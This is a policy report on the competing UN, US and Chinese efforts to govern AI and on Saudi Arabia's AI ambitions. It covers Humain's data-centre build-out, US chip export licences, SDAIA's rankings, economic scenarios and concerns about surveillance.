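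The ITU, with Rwanda's president and the head of Salesforce, also launched an AI for Good Global Commission in July. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from NVIDIA, Amazon and Microsoft, and its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Member companies that own chips and cloud services could promise computing capacity, which few of the ministers at the Dialogue could do, but these companies also have an obvious interest in finding new customers.

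The next scheduled events are the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and a global AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva from 21 June. If Saudi Arabia wants to turn its appeal into a programme, the New York meeting is the natural deadline.

### Governments for and against UN-led rules

The strongest support for a central UN role comes from developing countries, for whom the UN is often the only forum where they have a vote. The G77 and China called AI "first and foremost a development issue" and asked for permanent support for capacity-building, more finance, practical results from the Dialogue and better coordination within the UN. Some governments also want law. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, called for binding international rules where voluntary principles fall short, and his main example was the military use of AI. Eswatini's prime minister wanted rules that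 inspectors can audit and remedies that people can use.

The EU backed the Dialogue too, but put its emphasis on an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

China says it supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI, but it is also building its own institution. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement for a World AI Cooperation Organization at China's Shanghai conference in July. MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) describes the organization as the first intergovernmental AI body. China says it will help other countries through the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. The group also urged governments in Geneva to refrain from unilateral economic measures that break international law, which is probably aimed at US restrictions on chip exports.

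The United States limited its involvement. It sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. At home, an executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release, and expressly rules out compulsory licences. Abroad, the United States prefers Pax Silica, a group of partners it leads.

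| Initiative | Led by | Participation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | the UN | open to all 193 members; 163 delegations came in July | discussion and shared evidence |
| Pax Silica | United States | 24 signatories | secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | 29 signatories | cooperation on AI development and governance |

The best argument for the American approach is speed. The panel estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while the Dialogue meets once a year. A technology executive speaking at a panel discussion in Geneva warned that rules could be out of date by the time anyone finalised them. UN negotiations also tend to produce wording that no country objects to, which makes them poorly suited to setting limits on dangerous systems.

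Guterres answered that incompatible national rules raise costs and protect no one. Rules can also stay useful as technology changes if they set a duty, such as reporting serious accidents, and leave the technical thresholds to a body that updates them. But the main difficulty remains, which is that Chatham House sees no way for the Dialogue to bind the United States or China. Those two countries have 90% of the largest machines, so a UN limit on training that neither accepted would miss nearly all the systems it was meant to cover. Common rules on what companies may sell would have more force, since American and Chinese developers both want customers in the other 191 member states.

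Many governments have declined to pick a side. El Salvador co-chaired the Global Dialogue and joined Pax Silica within weeks of the meeting. Costa Rica and Kazakhstan, which both argued for compatible rules in their Geneva speeches, joined at the same summit in June. Alswaha's promise to link East and West suggests that Saudi Arabia also wants to work with everyone.

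## What Saudi Arabia stands to gain or lose

Saudi Arabia buys its AI chips and most of its leading models abroad. It probably gains most if AI progress stays steady and the United States keeps licensing chip exports, and loses most if progress accelerates inside a few foreign companies. The government has billions of dollars at stake, mainly through Humain, a state-owned company that builds data centres, AI models and software.

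### The government as regulator and investor

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, set up Humain in May 2025. According to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026), the state oil company Aramco has since acquired 49% of Humain in a deal that includes about $2.6 billion in cash, and the PIF keeps 51%. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the PIF and SDAIA's board. He also chairs Humain, according to the anonymous website vision2030.pages.dev.

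The communications ministry, whose minister made the Geneva appeal, has an agreement with Humain that covers AI infrastructure, investment opportunities and specialised studies, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Communications Ministry, HUMAIN Sign Agreement to Strengthen Kingdom’s AI Infrastructure* (2026). The wider global access to AI that the ministry is calling for would also give Humain a market.

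SDAIA's spokesman, Al-Shahrani, told Al-Eqtisadiah that it concentrates on government bodies, policy and legislation, and that questions about corporate investment should go to the companies. But SDAIA developed the early versions of Allam, an Arabic language model, and Humain now sells products built on it. This doesn't show that SDAIA would change a finding to suit the PIF, but a study forecasting a glut of data centres would be awkward for the man who chairs both organisations.

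### Data centres built and announced

Saudi data-centre capacity grew from 68 megawatts in 2021 to 467 megawatts in early 2026, according to official figures reported by Hancock (2026) in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*. Humain alone wants 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and over 6 gigawatts by 2034. Arab News gives Humain's 2030 target as 3 gigawatts, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

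Much less capacity is running. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in August 2025 that its first sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, would open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). A year later, Humain and its suppliers announced that systems with AMD chips were serving customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). It is unclear how much of the promised capacity those systems provide.

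The shortfall is easier to measure at Oxagon, the industrial city of the Neom development on the Red Sea. In February 2025, Neom and the developer DataVolt planned a first phase of 1.5 gigawatts by 2028. Humain and DataVolt are now building 100 megawatts, one-fifteenth of that capacity, due in 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The cloud company Nebius has also signed up to the site, but only under a preliminary framework agreement, according to TradeArabia's *Humain, DataVolt join forces with Nebius for giga AI campus in NEOM* (2026).

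Other projects are at an earlier stage. In October, Humain was still seeking a builder for a 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh, estimated to cost $1 billion (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). Its 6-gigawatt campus had only reached early contractor involvement, in which a builder joins before the design is final (MEED, *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026).

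Two November loans give a rough idea of the total cost. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that the state's National Infrastructure Fund will lend Humain up to $293 million for chips that use about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve 1 gigawatt. The chip loan comes to $11.7 million per megawatt, and the Riyadh building costs about $10 million per megawatt. At those prices, chips and buildings for 1.9 gigawatts would cost roughly $41 billion. This is probably too low, because lenders rarely cover the full price of equipment.

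Aramco's cash would pay for about 6% of that. The PIF also wants its companies to rely on it less, so Humain is trying to raise a $2.5 billion fund and aims to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Hancock quotes an adviser who says public investors would then be buying during construction, with most of the spending still to come.

Paying for the grid first makes sense. Nexithon Technologies sees it as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. If that bet is wrong, the loss is limited, because a substation can still serve a factory or a desalination plant, while unused AI chips lose value every year.

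### Chip supply under US licences

Humain's chip supply still depends on US government approval, as Amin said it did in 2025 (Capacity, *How Humain plans to use US chips*, 2025). The largest authorisation on record came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department allowed exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to Humain and the Emirati company G42. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, 2026).

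Humain's latest plan with Nvidia involves about 27,000 chips for 84 megawatts of capacity, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That works out to 3.1 kilowatts per chip, a ratio that can be used to convert chip counts into capacity.

| | Chips | Capacity at 3.1 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi regulatory approval, August 2025 | 18,000 | 56 MW |
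| Plan with Nvidia, October 2026 | 27,000 | 84 MW |
| US authorisation, November 2025 | up to 35,000 | 109 MW |
| Humain's purchase plan, November 2025 | 600,000 | 1,870 MW |

The purchase plan almost exactly matches the 1.9-gigawatt target for 2030. Even if Humain alone can buy 35,000 chips, the US has authorised only about 6% of the chips needed to meet the target.

The UAE has a better arrangement than Saudi Arabia for buying advanced chips from the US. In July 2026, the US let the UAE's government and approved companies, including G42, buy them without licences (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help in the war with Iran and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. Saudi Arabia had no such exemption as of September. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst of Gulf technology policy, told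 Hancock that Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for a similar deal.

A new US rule that took effect on 19 November restores licence requirements for three groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US has long listed Saudi Arabia in one of these groups, D:4, so the requirements almost certainly apply to it.

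The rule also covers how a data centre uses its chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese companies, or companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips provide. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), says the aim is to stop companies getting around chip controls by renting computers in third countries. Humain could still serve a small Chinese customer, but it would need US permission to host a major Chinese AI developer. That makes it harder for the kingdom to keep the promise its minister made in Geneva to connect East and West.

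The supply of chips could tighten further. Some members of Congress want to add chip-control bills to the annual defence act, and Nvidia has lost Jensen Huang, who had personal ties to Gulf leaders. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but to check more carefully who uses the chips and to announce fewer new deals.

### Arabic models and the 2050 goal

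Humain has expanded from Allam to a chatbot called Humain Chat and business software called Humain One, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). An Arabic model is probably Saudi Arabia's most realistic contribution to AI, because foreign developers have less reason to get the kingdom's dialects and institutions right. Such a model could also keep government services running if a foreign supplier withdrew.

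Chips may not be the main obstacle to a much stronger model. The 25 megawatts in the November loan would power about 8,000 chips at 3.1 kilowatts each. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under five months. Anthropic says it used less than that for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. But developers also need chips for experiments before the training run, and staff who know which experiments to try. Humain has also promised much of its capacity to others. An unnamed US customer will get 50 of the 84 megawatts planned with Nvidia, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

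The kingdom's official ambition goes further than Arabic. In February 2025, Mohammed Alotaibi, acting head of its Research, Development and Innovation Authority, set a national goal of developing "aligned" AGI (AGI that does what people intend) by 2050. Middle East AI News' *AGI by 2050 tops Saudi R&D goals* lists it with two other "moonshots": five AI-run cities by 2040 and a large, reliable quantum computer by 2045.

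The Saudi deadline fits the later forecasts in SDAIA's 2025 study. But if Google DeepMind's founders are right, foreign companies will have AGI about 20 years before then. A national AGI would then be a way to gain independence, like a national airline, and the kingdom could probably reach its goal early by adapting someone else's system. The goal would be more useful if the agency said whether an adapted system counts.

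### SDAIA's November 2026 rankings

SDAIA's November study is the government's own account of its progress. It ranks the kingdom third both for growth in AI talent and for developing leading models, and reports a 115.8% rise in data-centre capacity, according to Akhbaar 24.

The capacity figure is plausible. An increase of 115.8% would take about 20 months at 60% a year, the average growth rate of Saudi data centres from 2021 to 2025. But that rate also comes from the government, so this only shows that its numbers are consistent.

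LinkedIn's data on the inflow of AI professionals supports strong growth in talent, but a ranking by growth favours small countries. A country that goes from 1,000 specialists to 1,300 grows by 30%, while one that goes from 100,000 to 120,000 grows by only 20% but adds 67 times as many people. The ranking for leading models needs even more caution, because the United States and China dominate the field and a country could come third with very few models.

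An outside index, Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, gives a more modest picture. In early 2025 it ranked Saudi Arabia 14th overall and first for government strategy, Middle East AI News reports. The index is older than SDAIA's study and measures different things, but the two results are consistent with a country whose plans are well ahead of its achievements. Similarly, SDAIA's training programme aims to train a million Saudis in AI and had reached just over 120,000 by September 2026, according to Al-Shahrani.

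### Three cases for a country that imports its AI

The following cases are separate from SDAIA's scenarios. They use the prices above for a 100-megawatt data centre, about $1.17 billion for chips and $1 billion for the building. If the chips last 5 years and the building lasts 20, the centre must earn about $285 million a year to recover these costs, not counting electricity, staff and interest.

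**If progress stalls**, chips will stay useful for longer because nothing much better will replace them. If they last eight years, the centre needs to earn only about $197 million a year, so rents could fall by 31% before it lost money. Rents might easily fall further, since every developer that had built for faster growth would have spare capacity to rent out. Humain would be in financial trouble if it had already bought all 600,000 chips, but not if it had mostly built grid connections.

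The kingdom would do well as a buyer of AI. Open models would catch up with the best closed ones, suppliers would compete on price, and Washington would have less reason to ration chips. Allam could come close to the frontier. Existing AI would still replace some office work, but slowly enough for people to retrain. The jobs building data centres would disappear, and the centres need few staff once they are running.

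**Progress stays steady.** Humain is planning for this case. Demand keeps its data centres full, and local opposition in the United States makes Saudi land and power more attractive. But chips wear out or become outdated. Replacing 600,000 of them every five years means buying 120,000 a year, over three times the largest known US authorisation. Newer chips do more work each, so Humain would need fewer, but it would still have to keep seeking US approval, and a refusal would do more harm as it built more data centres.

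Saudi Arabia's best source of bargaining power would be customers whom Washington doesn't want to upset, because an American company that runs its service from Riyadh has a reason to lobby for Saudi licences. But the benefits may go abroad too. Amin reportedly said in 2025 that only about 1% of Humain's customers were in Saudi Arabia (*Saudi AI Firm Humain Says Capacity Is Sold Out*, on the news aggregator Particle.news). Renting out machines brings in money but does little for Saudi clerks whose jobs are at risk. Intel, which sells chips in the kingdom, told Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) that the next challenge is to turn computing power into economic value.

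If progress accelerates inside a few foreign companies, computing power would become extremely valuable, because developers could use it to run AI systems that do research. Humain's existing chips could earn very high rents. New ones would be hard to get, since the leading companies would want them and the US government might want to keep them in the United States. The kingdom could end up with 1 gigawatt of grid connections and few chips to use the power.

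Saudi Arabia would have the least bargaining power if one company had a large lead. That company could keep its best model to itself, or sell access on terms that customers would have to accept. Hosting some of the company's machines would give Saudi Arabia a little leverage, but the company could move the work elsewhere, and if Saudi Arabia seized the machines, it could not expect to get more chips.

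Jobs would also be most at risk. Saudi public finances are better protected than most, because the kingdom has no personal income tax and a fall in wages would do less direct damage to the budget than in Europe. The state could support citizens from oil and investment income. Foreigners, who hold most private-sector jobs, would probably get less help. Families in South Asia and Egypt would lose the money sent home by workers who lost their jobs.

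In Korinek and Suh's model, income moves from workers to owners of capital when wages collapse. The natural hedge is therefore to own shares in the companies that pull ahead. Humain plans a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion, but Amin says it will invest only in companies that use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. This condition may create local jobs in the steady case, but it makes the fund a poor hedge against acceleration, because the companies most worth owning would have the least need to accept it.

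### Criticisms and replies

The most serious criticism is that AI makes it easier for an authoritarian government to watch its critics. In 2022, a Saudi appeals court sentenced the doctoral student Salma al-Shehab to 34 years in prison over posts on Twitter. Later rulings cut her sentence, and the authorities released her in 2025. Finding such posts once took informers or many hours of reading, but a language model can search millions of posts. SDAIA's role adds to the concern because the kingdom's data protection law made it responsible for supervising compliance, and it also runs platforms that connect government data.

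Critics object that Saudis have no independent body that could stop a security agency from using AI against them. The government's main answer is its 2022 ethics principles, which include fairness, privacy and accountability. Al-Eqtisadiah also reports that the kingdom has developed more than 12 tools for governing AI. These principles and tools could prevent some harms, such as a biased hiring system, but they don't create an independent body of that kind.

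The principles also call for people to supervise AI systems and answer for the results. Similarly, a Saudi newspaper feature, *Saudi Arabia’s AI ambitions put human oversight in focus* (Hussain, 2026), describes oversight as critical for decisions that affect safety, livelihoods and trust. That standard is sensible, but the article doesn't bind ministries. A right to have a person review an automated decision within, say, 30 days would be easier to enforce.

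Humain has responded to its dependence on US approval by deepening its American ties, and it has spread its orders among Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. Using several suppliers protects it if one runs short or raises prices, but not if the US government withholds approval, because all three are American.

Running 1.9 gigawatts of data centers all year would use about 17 terawatt-hours of electricity, around 4% of what Saudi Arabia generates. Running 6 gigawatts would use about 12%, not counting cooling. Most Saudi power comes from oil and gas, so emissions would rise unless new solar and wind farms met the added demand. The developers say Oxagon will use renewable energy and advanced cooling.

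Water is probably a smaller problem nationally than it sounds. At 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a common US average, 1.9 gigawatts would need about 30 million cubic metres a year. Saudi desalination plants produce that in roughly three days. The demand could still strain water supplies in inland cities such as Riyadh, which pumps its desalinated water hundreds of kilometres from the coast.

War is another physical risk, because Dammam lies on the Gulf, across from Iran, and a data centre is a large, fixed target. Humain says its timetable is on track despite the conflict.

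As a seller of computing power, Saudi Arabia would gain if governments treated AI as a basic need and if they left most rules to individual states. In 2025, its communications regulator published a draft law that would let foreign governments keep data in Saudi Arabia under their own laws. Strict international limits on training could leave Humain with fewer customers.

The government can fairly reply that poorer countries also want more places to buy computing power, and that the United States and China defend their own companies too. Saudi Arabia still has an interest of its own, even if other countries share it. Readers of SDAIA's study can check whether any scenario includes a binding limit on AI development and, if so, whether SDAIA counts the safety benefits as well as the lost business.
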